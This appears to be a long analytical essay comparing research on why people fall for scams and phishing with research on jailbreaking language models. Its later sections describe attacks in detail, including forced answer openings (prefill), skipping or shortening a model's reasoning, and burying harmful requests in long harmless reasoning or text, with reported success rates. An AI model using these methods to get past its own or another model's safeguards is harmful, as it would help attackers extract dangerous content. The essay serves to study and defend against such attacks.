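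Fraudsters' use of urgency is well documented. The UK Office of Fair Trading's *The psychology of scams* (2009), based on research by psychologists at the University of Exeter, found it in scam mailings and concluded that it reduces the reader's motivation to consider the offer objectively. But the presence of urgent phrases in scam letters is little evidence of how well they work. The research also found that scams relied most consistently on other techniques, namely appearing to come from an official or well-known organisation and appealing to strong desires and fears, often with an enormous prize.

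### Victims who thought hard

The Exeter researchers interviewed scam victims, analysed scam letters by computer, gave questionnaires to victims and non-victims, and posted a simulated prize-draw scam to members of the public. Victims reported putting more effort into analysing the offer than non-victims did, although the researchers had expected victims to have given it too little thought.

The researchers add that victims may have reported more effort because many non-victims throw scam letters away after a glance, while a victim has by definition read the letter and become involved. The result might differ if the comparison included only people who read the whole letter. The figures are also self-reported, and someone who has lost money may prefer to remember having been careful.

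Even with that caveat, the finding fits poorly with a simple version of the analogy. The people who threw the letter away stayed safe by recognising a type of message, without deliberating at length. In the terms of the rescue test, their check was quick and still caught nearly everything, so the researchers suggest teaching people to recognise scams at a glance. But they also note that a new kind of scam is likely to get past people who have learned the old ones.

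Knowledge of the subject did not protect victims either. They often knew more than average about it, and people who entered legitimate lotteries and prize draws were more likely to fall for fake ones. This could again be a selection effect, since people with no interest in lotteries have little reason to open the letter. But knowledge may also give victims more ways to justify the offer to themselves.

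Some victims had noticed that something was wrong but treated the payment as a long-odds bet, small enough to risk in case the prize was real. Others kept their decision from family and friends, and the researchers suspected that they were afraid of being told what they already half knew. More time to examine the letter would not have helped these people much, because they had recognised the problem and went ahead anyway, as a model does when it complies despite recognising harm.

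Long frauds are the hardest to explain as a simple failure to think. In a romance or investment fraud, the victim may have weeks to consider the situation while the fraudster builds trust. Scammers also ask for small steps first, which make the victim feel committed to continuing. Without information from outside the relationship, the victim reasons from evidence the fraudster has supplied, and careful reasoning from false evidence can make a person more confident in the wrong conclusion.

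*Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud*, an October 2025 report by Axiom Economics for the UK Payment Systems Regulator, reflects this mixture of causes. It covers frauds in which victims are tricked into sending the money themselves. These frauds cost more than 180,000 people in the UK about £0.5 billion a year. The report names four main weaknesses that fraudsters exploit: attraction to scarce offers, willingness to trust, readiness to take a convincing imitation for the real thing, and susceptibility to being rushed. Only the last is directly about lack of time. Trust and convincing imitation give the victim false beliefs, which can last for months.

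### Delays, warnings and a way out

If hurried people make worse decisions, slowing them down should help. Banks and email providers have tried this by adding friction, making risky actions slightly slower or harder. The results allow a rough comparison between giving people time and directing their attention.

In *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) built a simulated banking app and gave each participant three payments to consider, one of them fraudulent. The scenarios were a bill for kitchen work, a laptop for sale on Facebook Marketplace and a demand for overdue tax, and the fraudulent version of each contained clues that an attentive person could find. The researchers paid participants to make the genuine payments and avoid the fraudulent one, and 8,958 people completed all three tasks. The control group saw warnings like those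 that banks already used.

Extra warnings about how much money the user could lose reduced the share of people who fell for the fraud by 18%. The most effective design combined prominent buttons for cancelling or postponing the payment with warnings that appeared mainly when the payment looked risky. People who used it were 81% less likely to fall for the fraud. These are relative reductions, so if 20 in every 100 people in the control group had paid the fraudster, an 81% reduction would leave about 4.

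When the fraud came third, the extra warnings no longer made a significant difference, and Akesson and colleagues suggest that people had become used to them. The buttons still produced a 94% reduction.

The buttons let people delay the decision, but they also gave people who already had doubts an easy way to stop, so this result does not prove that a pause for thought prevents fraud. People who have doubts but see no obvious way out need a different remedy from people who have not thought about the risk. The experiment also paid participants to avoid fraud, so they probably had checking in mind from the start, whereas real customers buying a laptop may not think of it at all.

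In *Restricting the Link*, Petelka, Berens and colleagues kept phishing detection in the background by telling 1,320 people that the study concerned broken links. They asked participants to go through 15 emails, count the links and judge whether they worked. Three of the emails were phishing. When a participant moved the pointer over a suspicious link, a small warning showed the link's real address. In some groups, the link then stayed disabled for two to five seconds. In others, people could continue only by clicking the real address inside the warning, which forced them to look at the most useful evidence.

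Both methods reduced clicks on phishing links. Forcing people to use the real address worked better than the delay alone, and the two together worked best. A delay therefore helps, but it helps more when something directs attention to the right place. People who had to wait kept the pointer over the suspicious links for longer, which is consistent with closer inspection, but they may just have been waiting for the disabled links to work.

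The warning also appeared on one harmless email, to simulate a false alarm, and the restrictions reduced clicks on that email too. Part of their effect was therefore to discourage clicking in general, much as over-refusal leads a model to decline harmless requests.

A delay of a few seconds can do little to stop a fraudster who has spent months gaining someone's trust. UK law has allowed much longer delays since 30 October 2024. A bank may now hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer is acting fraudulently. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the suspicion must have an objective factual basis, and being unusual does not by itself make a payment suspicious. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and cover any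 interest or charges that directly result from it.

The hold is meant to let the bank investigate and contact the payer or others, such as the police. It gives the customer time to think and brings in somebody who is not under the fraudster's influence and may know things the customer doesn't. Firms that responded to the authority's consultation wanted to use the time to talk customers out of the payment. They warned that a customer who trusts the fraudster might send the money through another bank if the first one refuses. The final guidance confirms that the rules do not stop a bank from trying to dissuade the customer.

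The amount of fraud that such delays prevent in practice is uncertain. The report for the Payment Systems Regulator supports slowing risky payments so that people can deliberate, but acknowledges that relatively little research has tested such interventions in real-world settings. Akesson and colleagues give two reasons why testing is difficult: fraud is such a small share of all payments that a live trial might need many millions of them, and banks do not detect every fraud. The report also warns that slowing legitimate payments has drawbacks, and that people learn to click past frequent warnings. Both problems are reasons to intervene only when there are specific grounds for suspicion.

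### Predictions for any system that checks requests

The human findings can be stated as predictions about any system that has to decide which requests to carry out, such as a clerk, a bank's fraud team or a computer program. They apply to a particular system only if it checks requests as people do in the relevant way, which has to be tested separately.

Load should most impair the detection of harmful requests that the system catches only with some effort. It should have little effect on blatant requests, because quick recognition is enough, as it was for readers with firm knowledge and for people who threw scam letters away. It should also have little effect on very subtle requests, because the system would have missed them anyway. If an attack raised compliance equally for all three kinds, lost scrutiny would be a poor explanation.

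The effect of a failed check should depend on the system's default. When staff are busy, a bank that releases every payment unless somebody objects will let more fraud through, while one that holds every payment until somebody approves it will delay more honest customers. Either way, load should make the system worse at telling good requests from bad ones.

Telling a system to check a request as it decides how to respond should help more than giving it the same amount of time without direction. It should help most with requests that show no sign of danger, just as the reminder helped people most with emails offering prizes. But it can only restore the system's ordinary performance, so a system that fails when undistracted will still fail. Even the undistracted readers in Pantazi and colleagues' experiments made large errors.

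Urgent wording should matter only if it changes how the system checks a request. A person who believes a false deadline spends less time on the decision. A program that uses a fixed amount of computation for every request doesn't use less when the message is urgent, so the wording could affect the outcome only through how the program has learned to respond to urgent messages.

If all the evidence a system is using comes from the deceiver, thinking longer should help little and may make the system more confident in a wrong answer. Independent information should help much more, as when a bank rings a customer and tells them something the fraudster left out.

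## Attacks that commit the model before it has considered the request

The best argument that jailbreaks suppress deliberation concerns timing. If refusal takes effect in the first few words of an answer, an attacker who chooses those words can prevent the refusal. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can write the start of its answer and let the model continue, and some commercial services have offered developers the same feature. A forced opening is a start that an attacker writes, usually one that reads as if the model had already agreed to help.

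### How deep safety training reaches

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave the standard account, using small Llama-2 and Gemma models. They compared each safety-trained model with its base model, the version that has been through only the first stage of training. Both read the same harmful request followed by the same harmful answer, which came from a jailbroken GPT-3.5. At each position *k* in that answer, the researchers measured how much the two models disagreed about the next token:

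*D(k) = Σ P(v) × log [P(v) / Q(v)]*

*P(v)* is the probability the safety-trained model gives token *v* at that position, *Q(v)* is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum is over every token in the vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

As a hypothetical example, suppose only two tokens are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts to help. If the safety-trained model gives the refusal token a 95% probability and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is about 2.0. If those probabilities are 2% and 1% later in the answer, the divergence is about 0.004.

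In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Safety training had changed how the models began an answer to a harmful request, but had barely changed how they would continue one already under way. That is enough to make a model look safe, because the probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

*P(harmful answer) = P(its opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)*

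Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. A forced opening then sets that factor to 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

The models' refusals were uniform enough for this shortcut to work. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. Qi and colleagues then made the base models start their responses with each of five refusal phrases. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Starting with a refusal could therefore make a model look fairly safe without any safety training.

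Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers when asked directly, but it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when its response already began with the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer. The rate rose to 51.5% with 10 tokens, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. It levelled off well below 100%, so the opening words strongly influenced whether the model complied but did not fully determine it.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the examples models are trained on. People who write example refusals do not start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely has one to penalise.

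Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can predict the rest with some confidence, and confident predictions produce only small gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust a model. Most of the learning therefore happens at the tokens that start the refusal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also explains the pattern by where gradients concentrate. Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes near-certain predictions, but the probabilities they measured were around 0.5, so it describes only a tendency.

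### What later tests changed

Models newer than Llama-2 have the same weakness. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) found an average attack success rate of 49.6% across several open models with forced openings of 5 to 25 tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model than Llama-2, refused fewer than 25% of harmful requests after a forced opening of 100 tokens.

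The largest study, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), tested 50 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 179 harmful requests. It tried 23 kinds of forced opening, with five variants of each. For nearly all of the recent large models, at least one of the 115 attempts succeeded on almost every request. But an opening that merely expressed willingness to help succeeded on only 19.6% of requests on average, even with five tries, while the most effective kind succeeded on 73.7%. This gap suggests that agreeable first words do not by themselves determine whether a model complies.

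Lyu and colleagues also found that a short harmful passage placed after a long refusal could still turn the rest of the answer harmful, so the first words are not the only vulnerable point. The model tends to continue whatever it is writing, and the start of the answer matters so much partly because that is where the model usually commits to one course.

Safety training can affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of training examples and measured how strongly training lowered the probability of harmful text at each position. The average effect over tokens 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale, and the models resisted forced openings better. Qi and colleagues had already reduced the success of forced openings to below 5% by training a model to recover from a bad start. One of them, Prateek Mittal, says in Princeton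 University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper training is necessary but not sufficient for stronger defences.

### Reasoning models and skipped thinking

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strong but Brittle*, say that forced openings largely fail on reasoning models because these models still reason about safety first. Attacks worked again when the researchers made the models skip their thinking stage. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b refused almost every harmful request asked directly, but it complied with 67% to 75% of requests across five test sets when its thinking was skipped. Those figures come from a version of the attack without forged reasoning. The main version also inserted forged reasoning, so its results cannot show how much of the effect came from skipping the thinking stage.

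These findings come close to a rescue test. If forced openings worked by deceiving the model about what the user wanted, thinking about the same request should have helped little. But Chen and colleagues used different attacks in the two conditions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking.

Struppek and colleagues came closer by using the same set of openings on gpt-oss-120b with and without a working thinking stage. At least one attempt succeeded on 25% of requests when the stage worked, and on at least 99% when it was left empty. In the formula for the rescue test, those rates imply that the check catches 75% of requests when it runs (*c* = 0.75) and that it almost never ran when the stage was empty (*p* ≈ 0.01). The value of *c* is probably too low for a typical attempt, because a request counted as a success if any of the 115 attempts worked.

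Even this comparison changed two things at once. In the first condition, the forced text came at the start of the model's thinking. In the second, it came at the start of the answer, where the model had less room to recover before the user saw the result. A cleaner experiment would let the model finish its own thinking, then force the answer to begin with the same text.

A mathematics test provides independent evidence that emptying the thinking stage removes useful reasoning. Gpt-oss-120b normally solved 96.2% of the problems, but when it could not think first, its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points under nearly all the forced openings. Struppek and colleagues forced the start of the trace in other models, namely DeepSeek-R1 and several similar ones. The harmful material typically appeared inside the trace, but the models often still refused in the answer.

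Skipping the thinking stage does not always make a model comply. Chen and colleagues' main attack succeeded on 1.76% of requests in one test set with Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model, which refused even without its thinking stage. Qwen3-4B also mostly resisted the attack. It averaged between 2% and 6% on four test sets and 21% on the fifth, on a scale where 100% means an extremely specific and harmful answer. Struppek and colleagues found that some newer Qwen models mostly reasoned anyway when given a signal that the thinking stage was over.

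The clearest counterexample is *SafeChain* (2025), which tested models from the DeepSeek-R1 family without a forced opening and found that they were safer with the thinking stage removed than when they thought as usual. The paper suggests that unsafe material in the traces carried over into the answers. A thinking stage protects a model only if the model uses it to consider whether to help.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that a simple readout of the activations at the first thinking token predicted whether a model would eventually refuse. Across four open reasoning models, the readout scored 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Turning thinking on changed the usual decision for at most 30% of requests. With thinking on, each model either refused fewer harmless requests but complied with more harmful ones, or the reverse.

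Forced openings may explain why skipping the thinking stage leaves gpt-oss so exposed, even if thinking rarely changes the decision. The models that Ri and colleagues tested without thinking could still begin their answers with a refusal, but a forced opening removes that chance too. The thinking stage may therefore protect a model mainly by giving it another chance to act on a judgement it has largely formed already. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it directly.

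An earlier decision also cannot be the whole explanation. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found requests for which different reasoning traces led the same model to different outcomes, so for those requests the trace did more than carry out a decision already made. How much the trace contributes depends on the request and on the model's training.

Developers can also choose where the decision happens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess the conversation and state a decision before replying, then repeated Qi and colleagues' divergence measurement. The effect of safety training now extended through the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded, instead of being concentrated in the first few tokens. Skipping the assessment should do far more damage to such a model than to one that decides at the end of the prompt.

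*First Token Matters* (2026) found that reasoning models habitually favour an agreeable word as the first token of a trace, and that their last layers override safety signals to produce it. This happened both when the model later refused and when it later complied, so an agreeable first token does not commit the model to complying if the model generated it itself and still has the rest of the trace to generate.

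### Making a model think less

An attacker who cannot control any part of the output may still be able to shorten a model's thinking through the prompt. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. Each mathematics problem came with a passage that the models were told to ignore. The attacker controlled the passage and wanted the model to give a particular wrong answer, such as the correct result plus one.

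The passage contained 64 examples of the behaviour that the attacker wanted. The "think less" version also discouraged the model from reasoning. It greatly reduced o1-mini's reasoning and reduced o1-preview's by far less. The attack succeeded more often than ordinary examples did, and the difference was much larger for o1-mini. This is what we would expect if suppressing reasoning helps the attack, but two models of different sizes are weak evidence for a general rule.

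This experiment is also closer to indirect prompt injection than to a jailbreak, because nobody asked for anything harmful and resisting the attack meant following the instruction to ignore the passage. It is good evidence that a prompt can shorten a model's reasoning and make the model easier to manipulate, but it does not show whether the same thing happens when a model decides whether a request is harmful.

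Most of the other attacks in the study did not shorten the models' reasoning, and some lengthened it, which suggests that successful attacks do not usually work by shortening it. Zaremba and colleagues also point out that a developer can monitor for unusually little reasoning, which makes attacks that shorten it easier to spot than many others.

An instruction alone may not stop a reasoning model from thinking before it answers. In *BoT*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models problems with a plain instruction to answer without thinking. Four of them never skipped their thinking, while the fifth, Marco-o1, skipped it 56.2% of the time. The study did not include harmful requests.

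### Does a forced opening prevent the check?

A forced opening might succeed because the safety check never runs. Or the check may run and flag the request as harmful, but the words already written still make compliance the most likely continuation.

In a chat model, much of the check happens before the forced words and is unaffected by them. The model processes text in order, so later tokens cannot change its activations at earlier ones. The harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal at the formatting tokens that follow are therefore identical with and without the forced opening.

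*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* measured how strong the harm signal was when a forced opening worked. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the opening reduced refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harm readout averaged 0.975 for the harmful requests the model then answered and 0.055 for harmless requests. The model therefore complied even though it had clearly represented the harm. A 14-billion-parameter model from another family also had a strong harm signal, and its refusal rate fell from 100% to 15%.

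It remains unclear whether the check stops working once the answer is under way, or keeps working but is outweighed by the model's tendency to continue the text so far. These two possibilities would produce different results.

| Test | If the check stops | If the check continues but loses |
|---|---|---|
| Use a weaker forced opening | Refusal depends little on the strength of the harm signal | Requests with a stronger harm signal lead to more refusals |
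| Use the same opening on a base model | It should have less hold, since there is no safety check to stop | It should hold the answer on course in the same way |
| Force the opening after the model has finished its own thinking | The model refuses, because it has already checked | The model complies despite having checked |

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports versions of the first two tests. With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 requests and complied with 29, and the strength of the harm signal predicted the outcome with a score of 0.63 to 0.72. This modestly supports the view that the harm check still runs but is outweighed, although the sample is small and differences in topic or severity could explain some of the pattern.

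The second test blocked attention from the early part of the answer to the forced words. In a base model, this cut the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. In the safety-trained model, the same block raised refusal by 21 percentage points. The forced opening therefore made harmful continuations more likely even in a base model, which has no trained refusal to disable. This is the best evidence that forced openings work mostly through ordinary continuation, though the study also found a smaller effect specific to safety-trained models that it could not fully explain.

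Recognised harm seems able to turn an answer into a refusal for several tokens after the model starts answering. Strengthening the harm signal over the first half of a short stretch of the answer raised the refusal rate to 42%, about as much as strengthening it throughout the stretch. Strengthening it over only the second half raised the rate to 6%, and strengthening it at only the first token raised it to 9%.

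Two other studies give conflicting evidence on whether the check remains active after that. Zhang and colleagues inserted a marker for a new turn into a running answer and found that a simple readout could detect harm from the marker with more than 99.5% accuracy. Harm was harder to read from the answer's latest token at the same point, which suggests that the model does not bring its judgement together at every token. Chua and colleagues, by contrast, saw the harm signal return during the answer. Under persona and rewording attacks, the refusal signal also became strong, but the model still continued. They averaged over the first 32 tokens, which may reveal a signal too faint to read at a single token, and they did not test forced openings.

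Zhang and colleagues also ran something close to a rescue test on chat models. They left the harmful text in place and made the model start its turn again partway through. In well-aligned models, the refusal rate returned to more than 95%. Asking a model whether what it had just written was harmful had a similar effect. After 500 tokens of harmful text, Gemma-2-9B normally refused at most 1.3% of the time, but the question raised this to between 95% and 99.2%. Refusal of harmless questions that sounded alarming also rose, from 14.0% to 20.6%, too small a change to explain the recovery.

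These models would clearly have refused if they had reconsidered the request. But a fresh start both prompts a new judgement and frees the model from an unfinished sentence, so the recovery is equally consistent with a check that had stopped and one that was still running but was outweighed.

The evidence for suppression in the strict sense is stronger when the required format leaves no room for a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compared multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security with open-ended versions. Two 8-billion-parameter models settled on a letter abruptly in their middle layers, whereas in open-ended answers the tendency to refuse built up gradually through the layers. The same pattern appeared in all three subjects, although their ordinary refusal rates differed greatly, so the format probably caused it. The models may have committed to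 a letter before a refusal could form. But picking a letter reveals much less than writing out a harmful answer, so the result may not carry over to full jailbreaks.

Nobody has run the third test in its clean form, but *ShallowDefend* comes close. After the model had finished assessing a conversation, the researchers overwrote its stated decision, and the reply became safer or less safe in line with the new decision. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a related weakness without a forced opening. In poorly aligned reasoning models, an internal measure of the intention to refuse stayed high through most of the trace, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Longer thinking would not help much in either case, because the model had already reached a judgement but failed to carry it into the answer.

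## Attacks that occupy the model with other work

An attacker who cannot control a model's first words or shorten its thinking may still be able to crowd out its safety check by giving it other work. This would resemble the way cognitive load makes people worse at spotting phishing emails.

Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi (2024), in *Cognitive Overload Attack*, claimed that language models, like people, have a limited working memory, and that piling on tasks until it overflows disables their safety mechanisms, with success rates of up to 99.99%. Their headline chart shows the success rate climbing as the load increases. But each point adds up all the successes so far, so the line could never fall. Suppose load made no difference, and each of six levels independently had a 30% chance of success. The cumulative rate would still reach 88%:

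*1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88*

The chart therefore cannot separate the effect of load from the effect of trying again. The study has better evidence that load impairs other work. The models' code-generated drawings of animals got worse as the load increased.

### What a model runs short of

Up to a maximum length, a model's whole input stays available, and at every step the model can draw on any earlier token through attention, which weights earlier tokens and combines information from them. It therefore doesn't have the small store that the working-memory analogy suggests, one that fills up. Yet models behave as if their memory were limited, and *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) investigates why.

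The test was the N-back task, in which a person or model reads a stream of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter a fixed number of places earlier. All 15 open models did worse as the distance grew. Their median sensitivity (0 means guessing) fell from 2.57 at one place back to 0.91 at four. Like people, they were especially likely to report a false match when the same letter had appeared close to the right position.

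When the models missed a real match, their attention was away from the correct letter in only 7% to 16% of cases, depending on the distance. At two places back, a simple readout of the activations distinguished real matches from these near misses almost perfectly, with a median score of 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own answers scored only 0.63.

Gong then intervened in the models' computation. Sharpening their attention raised sensitivity by a median of 0.05, while removing half of the information identifying the other letters raised it by 0.60. The models had found the right letter and its position, but the other letters interfered with the decision. Some theories of human working memory also attribute its limits to interference, so the comparison with people has some basis. But "overload" is a misleading name for the problem, because nothing in the model overflows.

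The task involves no harmful requests, but if refusal works in a similar way, harmless work could weaken it even when the model accurately represents the harm. In that case, removing the competing material should help more than increasing the model's attention to the request.

### Refusal dilution

The most detailed measurements come from *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, which first appeared in October 2025 and was later revised. Putting a long stretch of harmless work before a harmful request led four commercial reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 3 Mini and Claude 4 Sonnet) to comply in 94% to 100% of 100 test cases.

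The researchers call their explanation refusal dilution. As harmless reasoning accumulates, the model attends relatively less to the harmful request. The request then contributes less to the refusal signal, which eventually becomes too weak to produce a refusal. They tested parts of this account on open models, mainly Qwen3-14B.

They measured the refusal signal by projecting the activation of the last input token onto the refusal direction:

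*refusal component = h · v*

Here *h* is the activation and *v* is the refusal direction. A high value means the model's state resembles its usual state after a harmful request.

The researchers varied the length of the reasoning by taking a long trace in which the model worked on a puzzle and cutting tokens from the middle, which gave versions of between 1,000 and 47,000 tokens. The prompt and the beginning and end of the reasoning stayed the same. The refusal component fell as the harmless reasoning got longer. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a weaker version of the same trend over a narrower range, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

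This comparison of lengths is well controlled, but the measured input ends with the puzzle-solving, before the part of the trace that deals with the request. The refusal component might recover in that later part, which the measurement does not cover.

The second measurement compares two parts of the prompt:

*attention ratio = attention to the harmful request ÷ attention to the puzzle*

In one analysis, the ratio of attention on the request to attention on the puzzle fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, a relative drop of 17%. This ratio is more informative than attention to the request alone, because attention weights add up to one and any added text takes attention away from everything else. If new text halved the request's share from 2% to 1% and the puzzle's from 10% to 5%, the ratio would still be 0.2. A falling ratio therefore means that attention to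 the request is shrinking relative to attention to the puzzle. However, the drop is modest, and the analysis covers only a small part of the range over which the researchers measured the refusal component.

They also examined the first tokens of the harmful answer in ten jailbreak samples. These tokens attended mostly to the harmless reasoning and little to the request. This does not prove that the model had lost information about the request, because that information could have reached the answer through later tokens in the trace.

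In the third test, the researchers selected the 60 attention heads in layers 15 to 35 whose attention ratio declined most consistently with length, then disabled some of them. Disabling six of these heads weakened the refusal component more than disabling six random heads, and earlier layers mattered more than later ones. This is good evidence that the selected heads support the refusal signal. But the test measured the refusal component rather than the model's answer, and disabling a head removes everything it does. A more direct test would restore these heads' attention to the request during an attack and check whether the model refused.

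Yang and colleagues found in a small model that the reasoning trace can also help maintain a refusal, so a model may still refuse when its refusal component is weaker. A trace full of puzzle-solving contains no reasons to refuse, which could matter as much as the weaker refusal component.

It is also uncertain when the refusal component weakens. If dilution is the cause, it should decline gradually over a long trace, but *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found a sudden drop just before the answer in poorly aligned reasoning models and linked it to a small set of attention heads that work against refusal. Both could happen in the same run. Measuring the refusal component at every token of an attacked trace, including the part about the request, would show how much each contributes.

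The loss of attention also occurs without long reasoning. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that attention moved away from the unsafe part of the request across different models and jailbreak methods, and that two existing defences worked better the more they restored that attention. Falling attention may therefore be a common feature of successful jailbreaks, including those that give the model no extra work.

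### More thinking, about something else

In a pilot test on one open model, *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* found that compliance rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 51% with natural reasoning and 80% with extended reasoning. This seems at first to contradict the idea that jailbreaks suppress deliberation.

The contradiction disappears if deliberation means weighing whether to comply, because a model can write thousands of tokens about a puzzle without considering that question. An attack that fills the reasoning trace with other work could therefore have the same effect as one that cuts the trace short, but a monitor that flags unusually short traces would catch only the second.

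This narrower claim needs evidence that the model considered the request less, which the length of the trace cannot provide. The pilot's three conditions changed both how much the model reasoned and how much text separated the request from the answer. Two further conditions would separate these effects. In one, the model would read an equally long passage without generating it. In the other, it would reason for just as long about the request itself. If compliance stayed high in the first and fell in the second, the cause would be the missing consideration and the competing text, not the act of reasoning at length.

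The paper also tested GPT-5-mini at three settings of thinking effort, with 50 cases each. The attack succeeded in 72%, 76% and 68% of cases, or 36, 38 and 34 of the 50. The largest difference is 8 percentage points, and its standard error is:

*√(0.76 × 0.24 / 50 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 50) ≈ 0.089*

That is 8.9 points, so the difference is smaller than one standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −9.5 to 25.5 points.

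Using the same 50 requests at each effort setting could make the comparison more precise, but not enough to show that effort affects this attack. The two rates differ by four requests. Even if only those four outcomes changed, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight. With so few cases, the results cannot rule out a substantial effect either. The effort setting also does not determine what the model thinks about.

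### Long text in general

A long reasoning trace is also a long text, so the attack might work through length alone. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, tested this by combining 80 harmful requests with long harmless passages. The attack success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 23.7% to 42.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, neither of which is a reasoning model. Long text can therefore weaken refusal without extended reasoning.

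The effect varied widely between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 23% to 29%, only about five more requests. Mistral-7B fell from 58% to 54.5% even though it refused less often, apparently because the long text also made it worse at producing a harmful answer. Mistral already complied with most of the requests without the attack, so there was less refusal to overcome.

Length alone cannot explain these results, and a simple limit on capacity would not predict them. Passages unrelated to the request had much less effect than related ones, and moving the request changed the success rate even when the total length stayed the same.

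In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested whether safety classifiers, which screen text for other systems, miss unsafe content because the text is long or because the unsafe part is a small share of it. They placed an unsafe passage in neutral text and increased the total from 256 to 32,768 words. Detection fell from 76% to 25%. When they reached the same lengths by repeating the unsafe passage, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. So most of the loss came from the shrinking share of unsafe text, and a smaller part came from length itself.

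They then tried to reverse the loss in six of the classifiers. Showing them only the unsafe passage raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. Keeping an equal amount of neutral text instead lowered it to 24.0%, so the improvement did not come from the shorter input. Increasing attention to the unsafe passage in the most relevant heads, by a factor of up to eight, added at most 6.4 points. As in Gong's memory task, removing the competing material helped far more than strengthening attention. These results may not carry over to a model that decides whether to refuse while working on something else, because a classifier has no other task.

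Long text can increase refusal in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of random text to agents' tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5's remained high. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, to about 10% in one part of the paper and to about half the original rate in another. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also became much worse at harmless tasks, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. A general weakening of safety with length would not explain why one model refused more and another refused less.

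### Disguise

An attack may also hide the purpose of a request by surrounding the request with other work. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) compared how 15 leading models responded to inputs that stated a harmful aim openly and inputs that required the model to infer it from scattered pieces of information. The researchers counted a response as safe unless it fully carried out the harmful aim.

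| Surrounding text | Safe responses, aim stated | Safe responses, aim inferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

Making the models infer a request's aim reduced safe responses by 45 percentage points even with no surrounding text, whereas placing an openly stated request in 64,000 tokens of text reduced them by an average of 5. For openly stated requests, GPT-5.2 gave no unsafe responses at any length, while Gemini 3 Flash's share of safe responses fell to 55%.

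The results partly fit the prediction from human studies that load should do the most harm when danger takes effort to recognise. Adding 64,000 tokens lowered the score by 13 points when the model had to infer the request's aim and by 5 points when the aim was stated openly. The comparison is imperfect because openly stated requests started at 100%, where a small weakening of the safety check might not show.

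Inability to decode the request does not explain the failures, because gpt-oss-20b worked out at least 95% of the harmless aims that Fu and colleagues gave it in the same scattered form. They suggest that reconstructing the aim and recognising its harm may compete for a limited amount of reasoning, which would be a form of crowding out. Consistent with this, raising gpt-oss-120b's thinking effort increased its share of safe responses at 64,000 tokens from 12% to 63%. In the pilot for *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, more thinking seemed to hurt instead. The two tests used different models and attacks, but a plausible explanation is that Fu and colleagues' models had to work out the harmful aim to answer, so their extra thinking was more likely to deal with that aim.

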